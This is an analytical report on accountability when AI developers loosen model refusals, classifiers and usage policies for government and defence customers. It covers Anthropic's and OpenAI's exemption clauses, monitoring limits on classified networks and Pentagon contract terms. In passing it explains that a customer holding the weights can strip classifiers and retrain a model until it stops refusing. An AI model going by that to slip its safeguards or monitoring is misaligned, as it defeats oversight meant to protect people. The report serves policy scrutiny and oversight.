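# Accountability when AI developers exempt government users from safety restrictions

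## What a government exemption changes

AI developers restrict what the public can do with their models by building chatbots to refuse some requests, using automated systems to detect misuse, and forbidding many activities in their terms of service. Some developers relax these restrictions for government customers. These government exemptions can take the form of a specially trained model, a change to the monitoring or a clause in a contract. Once a developer lifts a restriction, someone else may need to find out how the agency uses the model and stop abuse, but it is often unclear who.

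Exemptions also arise outside weapons and spying. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic says it worked promptly with the government and outside partners to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. The episode appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025). Government lawyers raised the refusals repeatedly in their briefs, but the court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought them malicious or even negligent, or that it was dissatisfied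 with the remedy.

The court did not say what the agency had asked or which part of the system refused. But *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a later post by Anthropic, explains how a public health agency could run into similar problems. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. Harmless and harmful work can look the same from outside. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. In August Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so an agency that studies outbreaks would almost certainly be affected.

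A state body can have a good claim to fewer refusals than an anonymous member of the public gets. That claim depends on who the users are and what they are working on, so it does not support an exemption for every agency and every task.

### Three layers of restriction

The court described three layers of protection on commercial Claude: training, systems that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. An exemption can loosen any one of them without changing the others.

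Developers commonly train models to decline certain requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer it towards some kinds of answer and away from others. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model has it. To change it for one customer, a developer has to produce a different model. Anthropic did this with Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), Anthropic advertised that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

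The detection and blocking systems run alongside the model. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers against rules and can block, divert or flag an exchange. A developer can adjust a classifier without changing the model. For the August change to Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exceptions for benign uses and retrained it on new examples. Anthropic can also lift the restriction for chosen customers. In a report on its safeguards, it describes giving some users models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, after staff manually check the organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security.

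Private customers get exemptions of this kind too. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, security professionals who pass a check can use Claude with fewer interruptions, and the programme has had three levels of access since October 2026. A government exemption therefore differs mainly in the circumstances around it. A bank's security tester answers to an employer, regulators and the police, while an intelligence agency works in secret and has legal powers that no bank has.

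The usage policy is a contract. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, distinguishes a usage policy, which binds the user, from a model behaviour policy, which determines what the model will do. He collected the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69, the most among developers that kept their weights private. The parties can change a usage policy by agreement, without any engineering. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity. The company kept its other restrictions for those agencies, including those on disinformation campaigns and weapons.

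Changes to a contract are also the hardest for outsiders to notice. In a companion post of the same title, Klyman points out that a company in a restricted industry can negotiate a permissive contract with a developer. The two of them then know how the model is being used, but regulators and the public may still believe that the published policy applies. The same reasoning applies to a government agency. Enforcement was no easier to see. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that three disclosed how they enforced their policies.

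The layers can change separately, so they may not match. A model may refuse a request that the contract permits, because changing the contract does not retrain the model. The reverse case matters more for oversight. If the developer has trained the model to comply and switched off the blocking, a prohibition in the contract works only as long as the agency chooses to respect it. An overseer would need to read the contract to learn what officials are permitted to ask, and test the model to learn how it responds to forbidden requests.

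Agencies also complain that they are not used to software with conditions attached. Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* reports that an agency can buy access to a model and only then discover that the supplier forbids some of the uses it had in mind. By contrast, buyers of Microsoft Office do not have to wonder which subjects they may use Excel for. The comparison fairly describes what officials expect, but it is weaker as an argument against conditions, because a spreadsheet does not analyse intercepted messages or act on its own.

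### Who runs the model

A developer's ability to monitor and stop uses of its model depends on where the model runs, which a customer can change while the usage policy stays the same.

When a developer runs a service in its own cloud, its systems can examine requests as they arrive. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* provides for detection and monitoring, blocking some outputs in real time, and warning, slowing, suspending or cutting off users the company suspects of violations. In September 2026 the company said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A developer can also withdraw a model entirely. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of releasing them, to comply with a government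 order against access by foreign nationals, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic employees in D.C. to meet with White House officials*. A developer can also revoke a single customer's access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said it had revoked a global telecom company's access to its Mythos model. The White House alleged that the telecom company had ties to the Chinese Communist Party.

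Even in the cloud, customers bargain over what the developer sees. Large companies objected when Anthropic required them to let it retain data from its strongest models, and in 2026 it responded by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic operates the detection, the customer keeps the logs under its own encryption keys, and no Anthropic employee reviews the material, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. OpenAI had announced a comparable system the month before, meant to monitor for safety without retaining prompts and answers, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). These designs separate spotting a suspicious pattern from reading what the user wrote. A developer might keep the ability to do the first after giving up the second, so an agency's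 need for secrecy may not rule out monitoring altogether.

A developer can see almost nothing of how its model is used on a classified network run by others. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands its model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It cannot see the prompts, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model; the court called the company's evidence on this unrebutted. A limited monitor on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. The deployed model is static, so Anthropic must train a new one to change its behaviour. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model before they approve it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

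The developer still decides how to train the model before delivery and whether to offer a successor. It also has whatever remedies the contract gives it, but it will struggle to use them if it cannot see breaches. It would have to hear about the misuse from an official, a contractor, a journalist or a court.

A developer has the least control when it hands over the weights for the customer to run alone. Klyman noted in 2024 that the German developer Aleph Alpha supplied weights to customers on their own premises, and that 12 of the 30 developers he studied published the weights of their main models for anyone to download. A customer with the weights can leave out the developer's classifiers and, with some technical skill, retrain the model until it stops refusing, so only the licence still restricts use. Klyman doubted how much a licence could do, because nobody had tested in court whether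 developers could enforce the use restrictions in one common family of licences, and few people had the job of enforcing them. He still thought clear terms deter some users, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors.

Whether its model runs on a classified network or it hands over the weights, the developer cannot see how the model is used or switch it off. But a contractor or cloud provider that runs a classified system could keep records and notice uses that the contract forbids. When an agency runs the weights on its own machines, no outside company is present to do this.

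### What accountability requires

Accountability requires one party to explain its conduct to another that has the information to judge the explanation and the power to impose consequences. If any of these is missing, the arrangement is weaker than accountability. For example, a minister may answer questions from a committee that knows too little to judge the answers, or an inspector may find abuse but be unable to punish it or report it to anyone who can.

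A developer that runs its model on its own cloud can oversee its customers to some extent, because it can monitor their use and close their accounts. Few people would choose a private company to oversee a state, and there are decent arguments that it should not have that role. But when a government exemption and a classified network together remove the company from the role, its information and power do not automatically pass to anyone else, so a legislature, court or inspector has to acquire them another way.

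Four instruments can supply the missing parts.

A usage log records who used a model, when, for what task and with what result. If only the agency under scrutiny can open the log, that information is available to the agency's own managers but not to a parliament.

An audit right is a power to inspect logs, systems or staff to check that a user has kept to the limits. It gives an outsider the information and requires officials to explain what the inspector finds. It depends heavily on the log, because an auditor who arrives a year later cannot check activity that was never recorded.

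Scope limits confine an exemption to named agencies, tasks, places or periods, and so provide a standard for judging conduct. Under Anthropic's exception for foreign intelligence analysis, for example, an auditor could check whether a given agency was on the list and whether a given task was foreign intelligence. Under an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, the auditor can check only whether the use was legal. If the exemption has a time limit, the agency must also ask for renewal to keep it, and the developer or the legislature can refuse.

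Legislative review means scrutiny by a parliament or its committees through reports, hearings, budgets or approval. Legislators have a public mandate and power over agencies, including the power to withhold money, but they tend to lack information. US law requires a Secretary of Defense who declares a company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars it from certain government systems on security grounds, to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Secretary Pete Hegseth made this finding against Anthropic in March 2026 and sent the committees six identical notices. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that none contained the required discussion, and Congress did not ask for more. The dispute was about procurement rather than how anyone used a model, but legislative review of model use would have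 the same weakness, because a legal right to an explanation does not ensure that committees receive one or press for it.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence shows whether these instruments work for AI. Company policies show what a developer says it allows. Released contracts are better because they contain terms that both sides accepted, but they don't show whether the parties complied. Court records are the most reliable source on how these systems operate because they include sworn statements that an opponent had strong reason to challenge, but they are only reliable in this way on the points the parties disputed.

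Older cases help show what happens in secret. Inspectors have long examined the interception of communications and other electronic signals (signals intelligence), and their reports show how much an outsider with access can catch inside a secret agency. Investigations of surveillance exports show what state customers did with products sold under conditions. Neither technology is a language model, so this evidence tells us more about institutions than about software. Laws and bills set out the duties that governments have accepted or might accept, and technical tests show what logging and auditing could do on a closed network if an agency agreed to them. Whether a company, a ministry or a parliament should set the limits is partly a question of principle, which requires weighing the arguments themselves.

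## What AI companies' published policies allow governments

### Anthropic's exception clause

Anthropic's usage policy lets the company tailor its restrictions, by contract, to the "public mission and legal authorities" of certain government customers. It can do so only if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the restrictions left in the contract and the safeguards around the model are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. The clause was in the policy that took effect on 6 June 2024 and is unchanged in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026.

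The clause is broad enough that a contract could loosen any of the restrictions. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish an exemption or to have anyone else confirm that the safeguards are adequate. It does rule out some agreements, since an agency with no legal power to collect intelligence could hardly claim an exception for intelligence work.

The exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic described in June 2024 are one use of this clause. They also covered work against human trafficking, but left the other bans in place, including those on censorship and malicious cyber operations. Besides limiting the exceptions by agency and task, Anthropic limited them to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous abilities.

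The 2024 limit on which models the exceptions could cover soon became hard to interpret. In May 2025, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under the stricter Level 3 protections, so on a literal reading the exceptions could not cover it. When Anthropic launched Claude Gov the next month, it did not say what level those models were at or whether the 2024 limit still applied. The 2024 announcement also introduced the exceptions with "for example" and did not name the selected agencies, so other agencies may have contracts with different exceptions.

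In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models that refuse less when handling classified material. It said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models, and that only people working in classified environments could get access. It suggested uses such as strategic planning, "operational support", intelligence analysis and threat assessment. Anthropic published no refusal rates or test results with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell which refusals it had removed.

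Most of what Anthropic sells to governments is more ordinary. Claude for Government, an application with a high-level US security authorisation for cloud services, runs the latest commercial models, according to an Anthropic help page. It gives an agency a more secure place to run the model but does not in itself exempt the agency from restrictions. Anthropic's current standard policy requires a qualified person to review an AI recommendation before an agency uses it to refuse someone a public benefit or decide an asylum claim. The agency must also tell the person affected that it used AI. It can grant a benefit without that review where the law permits.

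The rules on policing have changed more than the exception clause. In June 2024 Anthropic banned every official law enforcement use except back-office work and the search for missing persons. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported complaints that this policy stifled police. Anthropic said in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that its new wording, in force from 15 September 2025, did not change what it allowed. The current text instead lists forbidden uses, such as deciding whom to investigate or arrest, and tracking people without their consent. Even if the two versions treat today's uses alike, the current text permits a new use that fits none of its bans, whereas the 2024 text forbade any use outside its exceptions.

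Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) also presented most of its changes as clarifications. The weapons ban now explicitly covers targeting and fire-control software and the arming of drones, and the surveillance ban covers the analysis of data already collected. These details bind ordinary customers, but the exception clause also applies to the new wording, so whether they bind a government customer depends on its contract.

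### OpenAI's approvals

OpenAI first banned military use outright, then moved to a system of permissions. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy forbade "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The revised policy still forbade users to develop or use weapons but no longer mentioned the military, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He declined to say whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision only as making the policies clearer and adding guidance for particular services.

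Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, criticized the change for replacing a clear prohibition with an emphasis on complying with the law, although much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and another critic, expected the narrower wording to allow support for military operations as long as nobody used the model to develop weapons. OpenAI later sought military customers. In January 2025 it launched ChatGPT Gov for US agencies. That June, its head of federal partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said she was working on projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories, according to The Washington Times (2025). Later that month, the company launched OpenAI for Government, which offered custom models for national security on a limited basis.

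By early October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbade use for national security or intelligence purposes without the company's review and approval. A revision effective 20 November 2026 extended that rule to law enforcement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) allow the company to grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This limits scope more tightly than Anthropic's clause does, although OpenAI says only that these uses "may" require written terms.

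Even approved customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions and observe OpenAI's prohibitions on using its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal obligations, oversight or accountability. It is less clear whether they must also observe the ban on developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones. OpenAI does not list this ban among the limits that still apply under an exception, and it requires human judgement over "the use of force", which would be largely unnecessary if no approved customer could use a model in connection with force. The policy most likely allows OpenAI to approve some uses close to weapons, but it does not identify them.

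### Google, Meta and xAI

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge on 4 February 2025, and two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google launched Gemini for Government in August 2025, and in December the Pentagon made it the first model on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. Google's separate policy on what users may do with its generative AI, as revised in December 2024, allows exceptions where Google judges that substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

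Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, warfare and espionage. On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite this ban. It extended the offer to allied governments in Europe and Asia in September 2025. Meta had already published Llama's weights, so the announcement gave these users permission but no new technical ability.

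xAI had less to relax. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 prohibited developing biological and chemical weapons and critically harming human life, but it had no general ban on military customers. In July 2025 the company launched Grok for Government and offered custom models for national security.

xAI's position was closer to the norm than Anthropic's. Of the 30 policies that Klyman coded in 2024, only seven explicitly mentioned weapons and only seven surveillance. He counted explicit wording, so a general ban on violence or illegal acts could still have caught some of these uses. Even so, many developers could sell to an army or a spy agency without making an exception to anything, and a search for formal exemptions would miss them.

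### Models with strong hacking or biology skills

Developers now also choose who gets their most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has one programme for security professionals and another for the life sciences. Under both, it blocks fewer requests but its usage rules still apply, so a customer may not look for or exploit weaknesses in a system without the owner's authorisation.

Anthropic restricted the first version of Claude Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations to secure their software through Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries to the programme. Those totals do not separate public bodies from companies, so they do not show which ministries or intelligence agencies received the model. They also do not show whether a public body with access was protecting its own networks or had a contract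 allowing more.

Anthropic kept the ban on "malicious cyber operations" in its 2024 exceptions but did not define the phrase there. An intelligence agency that breaks into a foreign network under a lawful order would probably not call its work malicious, but the network's owner would. If the ban covers only unlawful hacking, it adds little to the law. If it covers all hacking without the owner's consent, an agency could use the model for defence but not for much of its espionage.

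OpenAI's arrangements are easier to trace to particular states. According to the news site NeuronFeed, in mid-2026 it set up partnerships to give trusted access to EU institutions and eight countries: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. The EU bodies included ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI also widened access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for selected US and allied government partners working on public health and biodefence. Still, most of the named recipients are countries rather than agencies, so a parliament that wanted to ask questions would first have to find out which agency held the account.

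### How the policies compare

The table compares published rules. Anthropic's and OpenAI's entries describe their policies of November 2026, and the other three describe texts and announcements from 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Who decides on an exemption | Uses that stay barred | Who monitors | Is the exemption disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, in a contract with the agency | No fixed list in the clause; the 2024 exceptions kept the bans on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations | Anthropic on its own services; it cannot see prompts on classified networks | The clause and one set of exceptions, without agency names |
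| OpenAI | OpenAI, case by case | Mass domestic surveillance, evasion of oversight, high-stakes decisions without human judgement | OpenAI, which says it also runs safeguards on its Pentagon deployment | The approval rule and some partners; no duty to publish each exception |
| Google | Google, by weighing public benefit against harm | No fixed list for government customers | Google on services it hosts | The general power to make exceptions |
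| Meta (Llama) | Meta, by announcement | Other licence terms | The customer, if it runs the weights itself | The groups of eligible customers |
| xAI | No general military ban to lift | Biological and chemical weapons, critical harm to human life | Not specified in the launch of Grok for Government | The product, not customers' terms |

None of the five companies gives an outside body a vote on an exemption. They differ more in how precisely they describe the limits than in who sets them.

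### Who judges whether the safeguards are adequate

Klyman objects that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Government exemptions make this problem worse because the company that decides whether the remaining safeguards are adequate also earns money from the contract, and the agency wants the restrictions loosened. The people an agency might watch or target have no part in the negotiation. A company can still judge well, but outsiders have no way to check whether it did.

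OpenAI wrote in its July 2026 national security principles that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI. It presented the principles as a way to offer transparency about its government partnerships. In August it launched *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, an initiative to give oversight bodies tools, training and expertise. This could be useful because legislators often lack technical knowledge, but even an expert committee needs to know that an exemption exists and what its terms are, which training does not provide. It is also awkward for overseers to learn about a product from the company that sells it to the agencies they oversee.

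OpenAI also defended its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon on technical grounds. It argued that other laboratories had reduced or removed their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI said it would keep control of its own safeguards, run classifiers and involve staff with security clearances, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. This argument has merit, because a classifier the company controls can detect a breach that the agency would never report. But the public had little more than the company's word for it. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract and was in effect asking people to trust its chief executive, the president and the defence secretary.

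OpenAI has also hired people to restrain it from within. Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, now oversees its limits on military use (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sarah Yager, its human rights lead, had wondered whether her job was a publicity stunt but says she has had some early success in influencing the technology's safety (Forlini, *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, 2026). Such staff can see contracts that outsiders cannot, but they work for the company they are supposed to check, and it can overrule them.

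Anthropic's published answer is less detailed. In 2024 it committed to regularly evaluating its government partnerships and their effects. Its terms for US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft go further, requiring customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. This gives Anthropic a modest audit right, although it has to know enough to ask and the agency supplies the answers. The strongest evidence that Anthropic's judgement can restrain a customer is its refusal in 2026 to give up two limits that the Pentagon wanted removed. The refusal shows that a company will sometimes accept serious consequences to keep a restriction, but not how carefully Anthropic weighed the exceptions it did grant.

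### Policies and actual use

A usage policy is poor evidence of what customers do. In 2023 The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce its ban on military use, and the company would not say. Days after OpenAI removed the ban, The Intercept looked through custom versions of ChatGPT and found signs that US military personnel were already using them to speed up paperwork. The work was fairly harmless, but it may well have begun while the policy still forbade "military and warfare" uses.

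A policy's wording can also be too general to show whether a real project is allowed. Anthropic forbids using its models to design or test nuclear weapons. In 2025 it said that wider access to Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, would support research on nuclear deterrence, among other subjects. This may not conflict with the ban, since deterrence research includes much besides weapon design. To find out, an auditor would have to see what the scientists asked Claude to do.

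Governments without an exemption also break the rules. Anthropic reported in 2026 that state media outlets and government propaganda offices had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which its policy prohibited. Anthropic could document these campaigns because it could examine how those customers used Claude, which it cannot do on a classified network.

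## What the Pentagon's AI contracts say

The terms the Pentagon has negotiated with AI developers are only partly public. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's contract had come first, and DefenseScoop reported it in June. The Pentagon initially committed just under $2 million of the possible $200 million to OpenAI, according to the contract database HigherGov. The four companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for national security work. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

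The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* provided more detail in September 2026. With help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the outlet had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted.

The four agreements share much of their text. The companies agreed to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and join tabletop exercises, in which staff play out imagined crises. In return they could receive test data and briefings on military operations and threats. Developers learn from these exchanges how the military hopes to use their models, but not how it later uses them. The Intercept reports no audit right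 among the terms it could read.

The agreements also call for the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that this is a conflict of interest and would rather rely on independent assessments. She is right about the conflict, but developers know their unreleased models better than anyone else. The Pentagon could use their forecasts and commission independent tests as well.

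Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, thinks the papers cast doubt on the companies' claims to have firm red lines. She points to a shared clause on refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". That clause is fairly weak evidence, since an autonomous system could be a supply drone or a software agent rather than a weapon.

### The dispute over refusal rates

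The most contested document is P00003, a modification of OpenAI's agreement. It lists work that OpenAI must deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI and the government both signed a separate page on 6 February 2026 indicating that OpenAI accepted P00003 that day.

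OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in their contract. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesman, said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon gave conflicting accounts of whether the version with "minimal refusal rates" was final. The Intercept had requested only final, signed documents, and none of the released pages was marked as a draft. When its reporters asked, the lawyer first confirmed that the version was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer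 said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, said he would look into supplying it and then stopped responding. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The signature page shows that the parties signed a document called P00003, but the page is separate from the text, so it does not prove which version they signed. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a draft and a final version could easily have the same number. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's, because it would still be true if the parties had signed a version containing the phrase in February and replaced the phrase later. Either party could settle the matter by releasing one paragraph. OpenAI's next amendment, dated 27 February, has a section under the same "Mission Models" heading, but the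 government redacted all of the section's text.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse requests. This is hard to reconcile with what Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote in March to defend the deal. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave" and would let OpenAI refuse any requests it wanted to. She may have meant only the final negotiations in late February.

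Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It may, but a model that seldom refuses can still run behind classifiers that block its answers. The released definition also does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the model to accept, which matters because a model that will summarise reports of a bombing is much less worrying than one that will help plan any strike.

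### The order to use "any lawful use" language

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, a month before the disputed signature, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth committed his department to AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered his under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

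The order applies to every part of the Pentagon and has no scope limits, so it covers both software that drafts travel claims and software that helps choose targets. The memorandum calls for measuring how quickly and widely staff adopt AI, but its unclassified text does not require logs or audits to detect misuse. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

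As worded, the order covers usage policies, not a model's refusals. The only kind of training the memorandum objects to is "ideological 'tuning'" that makes a model's answers less truthful. But suppliers' lawyers expected the order to have wider effects. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) advised contractors to prepare for "any lawful use" expectations about model behavior and suggested that some might need a separate product for the Pentagon.

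Companies that accepted the same permission supplied different models. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI agreed to "all lawful uses" on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted the clause but offered the same ChatGPT that the public uses, which could still refuse requests. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), which covered the launch in August, reported that OpenAI and Pentagon officials said in background talks that they did not want to use models on that platform for combat. That was a statement of intent, and under an "any lawful use" clause the Pentagon could change its mind without asking OpenAI.

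### OpenAI's published terms on surveillance

OpenAI signed a further agreement on 27 February 2026 to put its models on classified networks, hours after talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic had collapsed. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes two paragraphs of the contract and two sentences that the company announced on 2 March, and describes the rest in OpenAI's own words. The Intercept asked for more of the wording that month, but OpenAI did not supply it. The quoted text first allows the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols, and then sets out limits.

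The February text requires the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and the main intelligence statutes and orders when it handles private information for intelligence work. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". It also prohibits domestic police work unless the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in law enforcement, and other laws permit it.

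Critics said this left room for mass surveillance, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the March wording, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepts that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had agreed on the additions but not yet formally signed them, though they may well have done so since. Evans said in September that the "signed agreement" reflects OpenAI's red lines, but the classified-network contract that The Intercept obtained predates the March wording.

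OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service, but it does not quote a clause to that effect. OpenAI's post refers to a "new agreement" for giving those agencies access, whereas Altman spoke of "a follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The difference matters to outsiders because the public learned about another modification, P00003, only through a lawsuit.

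The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls terms such as "intentionally", "deliberate" and "unconstrained" weasel words. It argues that the government has for years described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental because it gathers them while spying on foreigners. An agency could therefore search a great many Americans' messages and maintain that it did not intend to conduct domestic surveillance. EFF also asks who decides what counts as "unconstrained". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly argues that such words give leaders options and let them avoid lying to employees if the Pentagon uses the model lawfully without their knowledge.

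Defending OpenAI's contract, Mulligan wrote that critics wrongly treat a single usage provision as the only protection against mass surveillance of Americans. She argued that US law already prevents the worst outcomes and that OpenAI had insisted on naming the relevant laws in the contract. She also thought technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to conduct it.

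This answers the charge that OpenAI relied on wording alone, but it leaves the terms undefined. EFF's objection is strongest on incidental collection, which neither the February nor the March text mentions. It is weaker on purchased data, which the March text explicitly covers. Even so, an analyst could search a purchased set of phone locations for a foreign suspect and argue that the thousands of Americans in it were not being deliberately tracked.

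The published terms don't specify who would settle such an argument. Pentagon lawyers would interpret the terms first, because they advise the officials who plan the work. OpenAI could then disagree, but it would have to notice the problem, and a prompt rarely shows the user's intention. For example, a request to summarise ten thousand messages looks the same whether the Americans who wrote some of them are targets or bystanders. If OpenAI found a breach, it could block similar requests or end the contract.

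### Autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions

OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract forbids using the system to "independently direct" such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same sentence bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but again only if those rules require a human's approval.

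The main rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires weapon designs to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a critic of the contracts, asked Hegseth in July how the Pentagon decides what level is appropriate, and pointed out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon writes and interprets the directive, so it largely determines the scope of OpenAI's clause.

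OpenAI says later changes in law or policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence that requires testing before deployment, but the clause on human control has no date. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had told officials to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. The memorandum did not mention the directive, but a court or arbitrator might still have to decide whether the clause on human control follows the 2023 policy or whatever policy is in force.

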